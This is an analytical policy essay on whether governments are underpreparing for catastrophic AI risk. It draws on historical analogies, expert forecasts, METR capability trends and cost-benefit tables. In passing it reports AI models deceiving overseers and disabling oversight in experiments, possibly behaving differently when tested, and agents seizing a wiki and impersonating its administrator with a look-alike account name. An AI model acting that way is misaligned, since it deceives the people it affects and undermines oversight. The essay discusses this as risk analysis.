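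False alarms do harm even when they come from honest people. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where more of the recent warnings had been false. Yet a sensible system for warning of very large losses will produce many false alarms. A government that vaccinated everyone whenever the chance of a pandemic reached 10% would be wrong nine times out of ten, but at 1976 prices it would still save money if the vaccine prevented most of the loss. The remedy is for warners to state the odds in advance, so that the public does not treat each year without a disaster as a failed prediction.

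Stated odds also let us calculate how much a year without disaster should count against a warner. Christiano put the risk of a takeover at 15% over three years, so by his own estimate there is an 85% chance that none will happen by September 2029. If none does, someone who began equally split between his estimate and a sceptic's estimate of zero should lower their confidence in his from 50% to about 46%. Campaigners who put the chance of disaster at 90% are risking much more of their credibility. If superintelligence arrives and people remain in control without having taken serious precautions, someone who began equally split between the campaigners' estimate and zero should lower their confidence in the campaigners' from 50% to about 9%.

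## How far does AI resemble these earlier cases?

An earlier case is a useful guide to AI only if AI shares the features that decided how that case turned out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) is the best-known official attempt at such a comparison. It was written for the experts whom Governor Newsom had asked for advice after he vetoed Senate Bill 1047. It examines moments in three earlier cases when Bommasani and colleagues thought regulation could have changed the outcome.

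**Internet security.** In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself beyond his control and within a day had infected 5% to 10% of the connected machines. Researchers had been describing weaknesses in computer security since the 1970s, but policymakers dealt with incidents one at a time. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that early design choices are hard to undo, so developers should build in safety at the start.

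**Tobacco.** By 1954 several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and one had found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. The tobacco companies' own research found the same link, but in public they stressed uncertainty. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. In 1966 the United States required a label saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that one-line warning, and they fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every packet. Lawsuits eventually forced the companies to release internal files and ended in a settlement worth at least $200 billion over 25 years. The lesson is that companies should disclose what they know about risks and outsiders should check it, because companies could otherwise distort the evidence.

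**Oil and the climate.** In 1968 researchers told the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, that carbon dioxide could melt the ice caps and raise the seas. In 1980 the institute published a booklet playing down the danger, six months after an engineer had warned its task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". ExxonMobil told the public that warming projections were speculative, yet between 63% and 83% of those made by its own scientists proved accurate. Bommasani and colleagues would trust a company's expertise but have independent assessors verify its claims, and would count simulations as evidence before any harm has occurred.

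They add that they are not suggesting that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. Many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks, though it is not yet clear whether they will live up to them. Some commenters on the draft went further and said that AI companies were already more cooperative than tobacco or oil companies had been.

The advice does not depend on the motives, since outside checks are useful whether a company is honest or not. The comparison is weaker on what those checks could find. In 1954 and 1980 much of the truth was already in the companies' files, and opening them would have ended most of the argument. AI companies know more than anyone else about their models, but they don't know whether a much more capable model would escape their control. Bommasani and colleagues correctly say that people could predict the great harm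 a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode. But physicists could calculate the explosion, and nobody can yet make a similar calculation for loss of control.

### Could anyone have secured the internet early?

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet policy, reviewed the March 2025 draft for the Internet Governance Project and called its account of the internet "really bad history". He was criticizing "anticipatory governance", the idea that regulators can prevent a technology's problems by stepping in early. He argues that nobody knows how a transformative technology will affect society until it starts to do so, and that people who look back credit earlier regulators with knowledge they could not have had. The draft seemed to place the missed opportunity around 1975, six years before anyone defined the internet protocol. In his view, regulators would have guessed wrong about most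 of the problems, and telephone companies and authoritarian governments would have used any central control to protect themselves. Mueller thinks officials can usefully look ahead three or four years at most.

An engineer had already described part of the problem. In *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care*, Metcalfe (1973) warned other users of the ARPANET, the US military research network from which the internet grew, that people were choosing passwords that were easy to guess, such as their initials or their computer's name spelled backwards. The telephone numbers for dialling in were widely known, and callers did not have to identify themselves. In the preceding weeks, intruders had crashed at least two large machines, and two high school students in Los Angeles had obtained the master password of a third.

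Fifteen years later, Morris's program got into computers partly by guessing passwords. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), an audit for Congress, says it also exploited flaws in two programs, one that delivered mail and one that looked up users, and used lists of "trusted" machines that could connect without a password. The audit cites a study in which researchers guessed up to 30% of the passwords in some files by trying the account name and a few variations. Reynolds's *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (1989) also says the program relied on "several known access loopholes". The sites that owned the computers could have closed the password route in 1974, at little cost and without foreseeing later technology such as the smartphone.

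Mueller is right on the larger claim. The flawed mail and lookup programs did not exist in 1973, so no regulator could have banned them. GAO concluded that even in 1989 no technical fix would remove every weakness and still leave the network as open as researchers needed it to be. The disaster was also smaller than the California account suggests. The usual estimate of 6,000 infected machines, a tenth of the total, came from assuming that every site was hit as badly as one university. A Harvard researcher who surveyed users put the number between 1,000 and 3,000, and there was no permanent damage.

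GAO's most useful finding for AI is that there was no emergency plan for responding to the program. Users who found it on their machines did not know whom to tell, and many sites disconnected themselves, which cut them off from repair instructions. The Defense Department's research agency set up an emergency team about two weeks later. Such a team would have been useful whatever form the trouble took, so its founders did not need to predict that form.

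Rules that depend on knowing the future have a poor record. In 1865 the British Parliament limited steam-powered road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Members were thinking of engines that weighed up to 14 tons and had already caused fatal accidents. The same rules applied to light motor cars until 1896, by which time France and Germany led in making them.

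Mueller's time limit supports waiting less than he intended. Christiano's estimate of takeover risk covers the next three years, which is within the period Mueller thinks officials can plan for. Mueller also wrote that there was no evidence that frontier models had been a "game-changer" for cyberattacks, but the break-ins of 2026 have made that judgment out of date. His objection is still a good reason not to write detailed rules for machines that nobody has built.

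### Boilers and tainted meat

American legislators regulated steamboats only after deadly explosions. In April 1838 the four boilers of the *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Ten weeks later Congress passed a safety law that required inspections but did not define what counted as safe, and left local judges to appoint the inspectors. The *Henry Clay*, which operated under this law, carried about 500 passengers and had two lifeboats. In July 1852 it burned on the Hudson after racing a rival, and at least 70 people died.

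Congress passed a second law in only 33 days. It specified boiler materials, pressure tests and lifeboats, and required pilots and engineers to hold licences. Enforcement remained local. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,700 people by one estimate. Its boiler had been badly patched, and it was carrying far more people than it was built for. Congress finally created a national inspection service in 1871.

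Meat regulation followed a similar course. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described the filth of Chicago's slaughterhouses in 1906, and Congress passed laws on meat and on food and drugs the same year. The largest meatpackers had opposed federal inspection, but came to support it because they wanted their customers back, and they made sure taxpayers would pay for it. The drug law required honest labels but did not require drugs to be safe or to work. Companies did not have to show that a new drug was safe until 1938, after a liquid medicine killed more than 100 people.

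Legislators therefore passed laws within weeks or months of visible deaths, but took decades to pass good ones. Each wreck exposed a defect in the rules, and legislators fixed only that defect. About 1,900 people died in the three steamboat disasters alone before the system worked reasonably well.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who warned | Was the mechanism understood? | Was harm already visible? | Who stood to lose from action | How long action took |
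|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | Engineers and the press | Partly | Yes, many deaths | Boat owners | 10 weeks from the *Moselle* to a weak law, 33 years to a national service |
| Meat | A novelist and reformers | Broadly | Yes | Meatpackers, until they saw a benefit | Months |
| Leaded petrol | Doctors and chemists outside the industry | Yes for high doses, no for low ones | In factory workers, not the public | Ethyl, General Motors, DuPont | 51 years to a federal limit |
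| Tobacco | Doctors and statisticians | The link was clear, the biology less so | Yes | Tobacco companies | About 15 years to a weak label |
| Nuclear arms | Scientists who were building the bomb | Yes | No | Governments that wanted an advantage | 18 years to a partial treaty |
| Oil and the climate | Academic and company scientists | In outline | Hardly | Oil companies and users of cheap fuel | 29 years from the 1968 report to binding targets |
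| Internet security | Network engineers | Yes for passwords, no for later software | Small break-ins | Users who valued easy access | 15 years to an emergency team |
| Ozone | University chemists | Mostly | No | Makers of CFCs | 4 years to a spray ban, 13 to a treaty |
| Pandemics | Health officials and scientists | Yes | In earlier pandemics | Almost nobody | About a year, then preparation lapsed |
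| AI | University researchers, company heads and staff | Partly, and experts dispute it | Break-ins and deception, no catastrophe | AI companies, their investors and competing governments | About 2 years from the 2023 statements to the first duties in law |

Governments have responded to AI quickly in calendar time. For most of the 65 years since Wiener's 1960 article there was nothing to regulate, though a critic could start the count there. However, AI changes more in two years than steamboats did. Bommasani and colleagues make this point by comparing AI with seat belts, which took nearly a decade to go from Volvo's invention to an American mandate.

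No row of the table matches AI throughout. Nuclear arms are the closest case in terms of who gave the warning. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that a growing number of studies draw lessons from that case, including what will not work for AI. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) explains the main obstacle to applying nuclear controls to AI. Fission requires rare materials and large plants, whereas a model is easy to copy once its weights are public. The inspectors Franck proposed could have counted every pound of uranium, but nobody could count the copies of such a model. The state of the evidence on AI is more like that on ozone in 1974, except that Molina and Rowland could name the chemical to ban, and those warning about AI cannot point to anything so simple.

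### Companies that advertise the danger

AI differs most from tobacco and leaded petrol in what the companies say about the dangers of their products. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence that smoking caused cancer. According to *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an essay for the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, they decided to ask for more evidence rather than attack the findings directly, and other industries copied them. Even the nuclear power industry always played down the risk of accidents. The heads of AI companies instead signed a statement that listed the risk from their own product alongside nuclear war.

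Industry denial kept officials from accepting the warnings about lead and cigarettes for decades. AI's leaders have accepted the warnings about AI, so the delay is instead in companies and governments doing what they have promised. A government that planned for AI as if it were tobacco would spend its effort getting the industry to admit a risk it has already admitted.

Kayser-Bril thinks the confession is a strategy. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and worrying about discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, harms that had already occurred. Talk of extinction made these problems look small and suggested that only the makers of AI could control it. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months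 later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the act.

His evidence is mostly about timing, and he thinks a secret plan is less likely than executives noticing that the story worked. Later events in Europe support half of his account. The EU postponed its rules on the present harms he has in mind, but not its duties on the most capable models, which bind the companies that supposedly gained. He also accuses the executives who signed the 2023 pause letter of ignoring it. That is fair in Elon Musk's case, since he started a new AI company the same year, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic never signed the letter.

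Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, raised a related suspicion on the day the extinction statement appeared. They wrote that the company heads who signed it were the people best placed to use AI to gain wealth and power, and that the rules they proposed would cement their position. They distrusted anyone who wanted to profit from bringing people fire "and be trusted as the firefighters". As a test of sincerity, they said that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Because the companies had not done this, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan inferred that most signatories thought the danger was a long way off, in which case more urgent harms should come first.

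That inference was reasonable in 2023. It is weaker now that Hubinger and Christiano put the danger within years and still work in or with the companies. A person can believe that a technology may be deadly and still build it because they think someone worse would otherwise build it first. That belief is convenient for anyone who wants to build AI, but people can hold it honestly.

The tobacco case suggests a better test. When lawyers obtained the cigarette companies' files, they found that executives had privately thought smoking more dangerous than they admitted. If the AI warnings are a sales pitch, private records should show that executives think AI *less* dangerous than they say. The little evidence that has come out suggests the opposite. In a 2015 email made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman wondered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, decided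 it was almost certainly impossible, and suggested that someone other than Google should develop it first. Coxon, who had no reason to flatter his former employers, also described developers' fear as sincere. Altman's email shows ambition as well as sincerity, however.

Many of the people who warn about AI have no commercial motive. Hinton and Coxon gave up their jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the threat to take them. Bengio and Russell are university professors, and Wiener wrote his warning before there was an AI industry. Some of those who warn have other interests, such as a reputation or a charity that depends on people taking the danger seriously. But the suspicion about motives applies fully only to the executives.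 Motives also have no bearing on whether the danger is real, and Lazar and colleagues do not claim that the danger is imaginary.

The difference from tobacco is limited, because a company can talk freely about a future catastrophe and still control the evidence regulators depend on. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) summarises earlier research arguing that AI companies do this much as tobacco and oil companies did, by concentrating data and computing power, paying for academic research and sponsoring academic events. Demands for proof can also delay rules without anyone denying the risk. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that calls for "evidence-based" policy protected tobacco companies around 1965 and oil companies around 1985. They propose that governments start with rules that produce evidence, and list 15 goals for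 such rules.

### Learning from a first disaster

Boiler rules improved because each explosion left survivors, wreckage to examine and a Congress that could pass a better law. An engineered pandemic or a huge cyberattack might also lead to better rules, though only after terrible harm, since most people would survive and could change them. After a permanent loss of control, people would by definition be unable to act on what they had learned. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues for this reason that responding after the event may be too late, and considers requiring government approval before a company releases a model and keeping dangerous research methods secret.

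People might learn from smaller accidents instead, but only if those accidents resemble the large one. A boiler that burst on a small boat showed what could happen on a big one. A model that behaves well while it is weak, or while it can tell that it is being tested, would build up a reassuring record that was little evidence of how a stronger model would behave. Ozone levels over Antarctica were similarly reassuring before they collapsed.

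People must also be free to act on the lessons of an accident. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses a race between two developers and concludes that a limited disaster would probably not slow it. In a simplified version of the argument, the first developer to release a system wins a prize *W* if the system is safe, which has probability *s*, and both developers lose *D* if it is unsafe. Going first is worth *sW* − (1 − *s*)*D* on average. Waiting while the rival releases an equally safe system is worth −(1 − *s*)*D*. The difference is *sW*, which does not depend on *D*. So even if an accident convinced both developers that a catastrophe would be twice as bad as they had thought, neither would gain a reason to wait.

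An accident may even make AI developers hurry. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has a probability *s* of being safe and its rival's has a lower probability *r*. If *W* is the gain from going first safely and *D* is the loss from a catastrophe, the advantage of going first is *sW* + (*s* − *r*)*D*. With *s* at 0.9, *r* at 0.8, *W* at 10 and *D* at 100, the advantage is 19. If an accident raises the developer's estimate of *D* to 200, the advantage rises to 29. Rival developers can all reason this way, since each can believe its own system is safer.

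The model assumes that the rival will go ahead whatever happens, and steamboat owners were in much the same position. They kept racing after the *Moselle* exploded. Congress could change their behaviour because it was not competing with them and could take away their licences. A first AI disaster could likewise slow companies if it led a government to impose liability or limits on all of them. No legislature has authority over both the United States and China, so similar rules for both countries would need a treaty, as limits on nuclear arms did.

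Irreversibility is a reason to act before the first disaster, but it isn't enough on its own to justify a precaution. If it were, a judge should have stopped the Large Hadron Collider. There must also be some evidence for the feared mechanism. For AI, experiments on models deceiving people or disabling oversight provide limited evidence.

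## Is uncertainty what holds back preparation?

Nobody knows how large catastrophic AI risk is, and people who defend doing little about it often give that as their reason. It could be a good reason, because a government that cannot tell whether a danger is real has other uses for its money, and the experts who would advise it disagree.

### How far the experts disagree

The largest survey to ask AI researchers for probabilities took place in October 2023. AI Impacts, a research group, got answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those it invited. It asked some of them how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5%, but the average was 16% because a minority gave very high figures. It asked others how likely this was to happen through people's inability to control advanced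 AI, and their median was 10%. The two medians are inconsistent, since losing control is only one of the ways AI might cause such an outcome. Many of the researchers probably had no settled figure in mind and worked one out on the spot.

Their forecasts of progress depended even more on the wording. They gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, they gave 2116, although an occupation is just a collection of tasks.

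Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is remarkable, given that they make their living from AI. But this does not establish how likely they think a catastrophe is, because someone who fears only mass unemployment might also want a slowdown.

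The best comparison of specialists with trained forecasters is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. It brought together 80 specialists in various dangers and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. They argued in teams for four months, with prizes for good forecasts and persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other of much. The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%.

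The institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median was still about 20% and the sceptics' about 0.1%. The institute also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two sides together, but even the best would have closed only a small part of the gap. If that is right, a policymaker who waits for the experts to agree could wait a very long time.

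Superforecasters have a better general record than the specialists, but it did not help them predict AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, they expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the specialists expected it in 2030. It happened in July 2025. The superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress most and also gave the lowest estimates of its danger, though they could be wrong about the speed and right about the danger.

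### How fast AI is improving

METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, has the best-known measure of that speed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined a model's "time horizon" as the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they typically take people. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

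In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, against about an hour in March 2025. METR's old estimate, according to *METR Time Horizons*, was a doubling every seven months. At that rate the horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year, compared with about 10-fold at the new rate.

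The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the estimates in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 27 hours could mean anything from 12 to 62. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so the early climb from minutes to half an hour was less impressive than it looked. Beyond half an hour, longer tasks are harder, so the recent doublings mean more.

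Other critics doubt that AI ability can be measured on a scale at all. A degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on a thermometer. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has a unit like that, so nobody can really say whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down.

The tasks on METR's chart are also mostly ones that a computer can check, which suits the way developers train models. METR's update added work that needs judgment. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for the intelligence explosion because choosing what to research next depends more on judgment than on code.

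### Forecasts that changed within months

The AI Futures Project is the small forecasting group behind "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its forecasts moved a lot in 2026:

- In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in the scenario. They later raised this to about 75%.
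- In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident.
- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, said that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

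The main reason for the November change was a single METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. Less than three months earlier, under the most aggressive version of the group's model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

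Lifland and colleagues tried several other methods, with results between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on METR's estimate, which outsiders cannot check, or on what companies report about themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible readings. Some of the public's uncertainty therefore comes from secrecy, although Anthropic gave METR access and let it publish its conclusions, which the makers of leaded petrol never did with an independent critic.

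Cotra's forecast shows how hard it is to judge predictions of AI progress. In January she predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she called her forecast much too conservative. The 27 hours measured in November is very close to her original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

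### The sceptics' case

The science writer Philip Ball has stressed how poorly experts predict, and plenty of evidence supports him. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later helped to run the 2022 tournament, collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. The forecasts were hardly better than chance and worse than those of simple statistical rules. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, now one of the most prominent people warning about AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still cannot hire enough radiologists. An expert on how neural networks learn may know little about hospitals, wars or governments, and forecasting human extinction requires knowledge of all three.

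But this is a reason for wide uncertainty, although sceptics sometimes use it to argue for a low probability. Forecasters underestimated AI progress on the Mathematical Olympiad and on the time horizon in March. If experts predict badly, their reassurances are as unreliable as their warnings.

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more careful argument that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can get a probability from past cases, as an insurer does for house fires, or from a theory, as an astronomer does for the path of an asteroid. Neither exists for extinction caused by AI, so forecasters rely on personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting numbers feelings dressed up as mathematics. Nor can anyone find out who is good at making these forecasts, because a good record on elections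 or mathematics prizes is little evidence of skill at forecasting events that happen at most once.

This is largely correct, and the contradictory survey answers support it, but governments must still decide what to do. Doing nothing is the right policy only if the risk is small compared with the downsides of acting, so an official who rejects every estimate of the risk and does nothing is in effect assuming the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize this. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject those that make sense only if it is high, such as restrictions on AI development.

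They also doubt that AI will change the world as suddenly as the warnings assume. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to rebuild the factories around them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will come more slowly because people and organisations take time to change. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks that a computer can check and its results on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

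Organisations change slowly, which is a convincing reason to expect slow change in hospitals and courts but a weaker reason to expect it inside the AI companies, where an intelligence explosion would start. There are few of those companies, they are eager to use AI, and they have already reorganised around it. According to *The Age When AI Develops AI* (Jeong, 2026), a Korean news report citing a paper by 22 researchers, the share of research tasks at Anthropic that AI finished by itself, with a person only supervising, rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. The rejected research papers are better evidence for the sceptics because they bear directly on whether AI can do the work, though how long that evidence stays relevant depends on the next few generations of models.

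Kapoor and colleagues want resilience instead of a slowdown, and call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means making society able to absorb harm from any cause, for example by patching software faster or keeping a way to run a water plant by hand. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against the risks. Resilience would help little against a superintelligence trying to take over, but it would help a great deal against the kinds of accident and attack that have already begun, and people on both sides can support it.

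### Waiting for proof

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel. The report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must choose between adopting rules that may not work and waiting for proof that may come too late. The dilemma arises because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks comes slowly and is hard to assess.

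Whether it is cheaper to act now or wait for proof depends partly on how likely the harm is to come before the proof. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *c* the cost of a measure that would prevent it, *L* the loss if it is not prevented, and *h* the chance that the harm comes before the proof. Acting now costs *c*. Waiting costs nothing if the danger is imaginary. If the danger is real, waiting costs *L* when the harm comes first and *c* when the proof does, so the average cost of waiting is *p* × [*hL* + (1 − *h*)*c*]. If the danger has a 10% chance of being real and the loss would be 100 times the cost of the measure, waiting is cheaper on average only if *h* is below about 9%.

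Much of the dispute between the sceptics and those who give warnings is about *h*. If organisations set the pace, harm will build up gradually and governments will see it coming, as they eventually did with ozone. If, inside a few secretive companies, AI takes over AI research within a year or two and hides its behaviour during tests, the proof may come very late.

The dilemma is also less strict than it sounds, because some measures let a government act and gather evidence at the same time. A duty to report incidents would bring proof of a real danger sooner, and would impose little burden if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

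### Which measures pay whoever is right

Suppose the United States is deciding which precautions against a catastrophe are worth their cost over the next ten years, and the catastrophe would kill a tenth of its population, about 33 million people. American agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million each, the loss would be $330 trillion.

The probabilities come from the disagreement above. The tournament's figures for a catastrophe on this scale, spread evenly over the decades to 2100, work out at about 0.3% per decade for the superforecasters and 1.5% for the AI specialists. The high end is 10% within a decade, which Evan Hubinger of Anthropic treats as a minimum, though his figure is for extinction. A firm sceptic might say 0.01%, or one chance in 10,000.

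The costs and effects of the three measures below are assumptions, chosen to be plausible. Each measure removes some share *s* of the risk, so its benefit is *p* × *s* × *L*, and it pays for itself if *p* is greater than *c* / (*s* × *L*).

| Measure | Cost over ten years | Share of risk removed | Benefit at 0.01% | Benefit at 0.3% | Benefit at 1.5% | Benefit at 10% | Pays if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
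| Incident reporting and emergency plans | $0.2 billion | 1% | $0.33 billion | $9.9 billion | $50 billion | $330 billion | 0.006% |
| Independent tests before release | $5 billion | 5% | $1.7 billion | $50 billion | $248 billion | $1,650 billion | 0.03% |
| A one-year halt to training larger models | $1,000 billion | 10% | $3.3 billion | $99 billion | $495 billion | $3,300 billion | 3% |

Incident reporting and emergency plans are worthwhile at every probability, including the sceptic's. Tests before release are worthwhile for everyone except the sceptic. The halt is worthwhile only for someone who thinks the risk is above 3%, so on these figures the tournament's AI specialists should oppose it and Hubinger should support it.

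The least reliable numbers in the table are the shares of risk that each measure would remove, which nobody has measured. If reporting and planning removed only a hundredth as much risk as assumed in the table, they would be worth their cost only if the chance of a catastrophe were above about 0.6%, and the superforecasters' estimates would not justify them either. But reporting also helps against ordinary harm. IBM put the average cost of a data breach at about $4.4 million in 2025, so a reporting system that cost $20 million a year would pay for itself by preventing five breaches a year. It would do so even if the chance of a catastrophe were zero, which meets Narayanan and Kapoor's standard.

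The halt might increase the risk if a less careful rival used the year to catch up, and it would then be a bad idea however high the risk was. So people who agree entirely about the danger can still disagree about a halt, and much of the argument in Washington about China is of this kind.

Another objection is that this method would justify a small expense against any imagined catastrophe if the loss were large enough. Officials cannot prepare for all of them, and finding the time would be harder than finding $20 million a year. So the feared mechanism needs some evidence behind it, as with the Large Hadron Collider, and there is more evidence for AI catastrophe than for most others. Governments also prepare for less likely disasters. The United States spends more than $100 million a year on finding and tracking asteroids, although the chance that one will end civilisation this century is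 tiny.

### Does doubt explain what is missing?

The test from the first section is whether doubt explains the lack of modest measures as well as drastic ones. It explains the lack of drastic measures fairly well. No government has halted the training of larger models, and a reasonable official who trusted the superforecasters would not want one to.

Incident reporting is a mixed case. California and the EU require it, so doubt about the risk did not prevent it there. The US federal government has only the task force's unenforced demand, so the public mostly learns of incidents when companies choose to disclose them. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to solve tasks together. In late May some of them posed as its administrator, using an account name with a Cyrillic letter in place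 of a similar-looking Latin one. OpenAI apparently knew of the takeover many months before it said anything. The case for telling the wiki's owner sooner does not depend on any view about human extinction.

Uncertainty is a very poor explanation for the lack of emergency plans, because a plan forbids nothing and slows no company down. Planning is possible even when the form of the danger is unknown. The emergency team founded after the Morris worm of 1988, for example, did not need to predict the next attack. In September, the 22 researchers in Jeong's report asked for several modest measures of this kind, including reports from companies on how far they have automated their research, and contingency plans for labour market shocks and conflicts between countries. The researchers included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, so governments would not have faced opposition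 from a united industry if they had granted the request.

Uncertainty may still affect officials in a way the arithmetic leaves out. When advisers disagree about the probability by a factor of a hundred or more, a minister may stop listening to all of them and never write even a cheap plan, let alone order the expensive halt. Doubt would then be a cause of the delay but not a good reason for it. The remedy would be a short list of measures that both sides accept, which governments could have drawn up long ago without waiting for anybody to settle the probabilities.

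### Did better evidence bring more action?

As the evidence for catastrophic AI risk improved, governments at first did less about it, the opposite of what we would expect if doubt were the main obstacle. In late 2023, when the case consisted mostly of arguments and signed statements, governments signed the Bletchley Declaration and President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs. Over the next two years, researchers caught models deceiving their overseers in experiments, and the length of tasks that models could complete kept doubling. During those years Governor Newsom vetoed California's strictest AI bill, President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and the Paris summit barely addressed catastrophic risk.

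Events in 2026 fit the explanation better. The White House changed course after Anthropic's Mythos showed how good AI had become at hacking. The September accord and the much stronger bills now before Congress followed break-ins by AI agents at real companies. The new measures were also strongest where the evidence was strongest. Trump's June order, for example, covers hacking but not the ability to escape control, for which there was less evidence. Better evidence of a particular danger does seem to move governments to act on it.

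It is hard to know how much of this the evidence caused, since a break-in frightens voters as well as informing officials. More technical evidence has had less visible effect. METR published its estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic on 5 November. Two weeks later, three members of Congress released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, the only major bill that would let the government limit automated AI research. But its drafters must have started work before METR's report appeared.

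Comparing governments avoids some of these difficulties, because they can all read the same research at the same time. The EU agreed on duties for the most capable models in December 2023, when the evidence was much weaker than it is now, and those duties took effect in August 2025. Congress has had three more years of evidence and has imposed none. Officials in Brussels had no special knowledge of the risk, and they were further from the companies and had less experience of testing models than their American counterparts.

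## Are commercial incentives what holds it back?

Outside China, nearly all the companies that build frontier AI are American, so Congress has far more business to protect than the European Parliament had. The heads of these companies admit the danger, unlike the cigarette makers of the 1950s. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers, investors and staff to rivals, and that risk could stop it from taking precautions its own leaders think wise.

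### Why each company goes on

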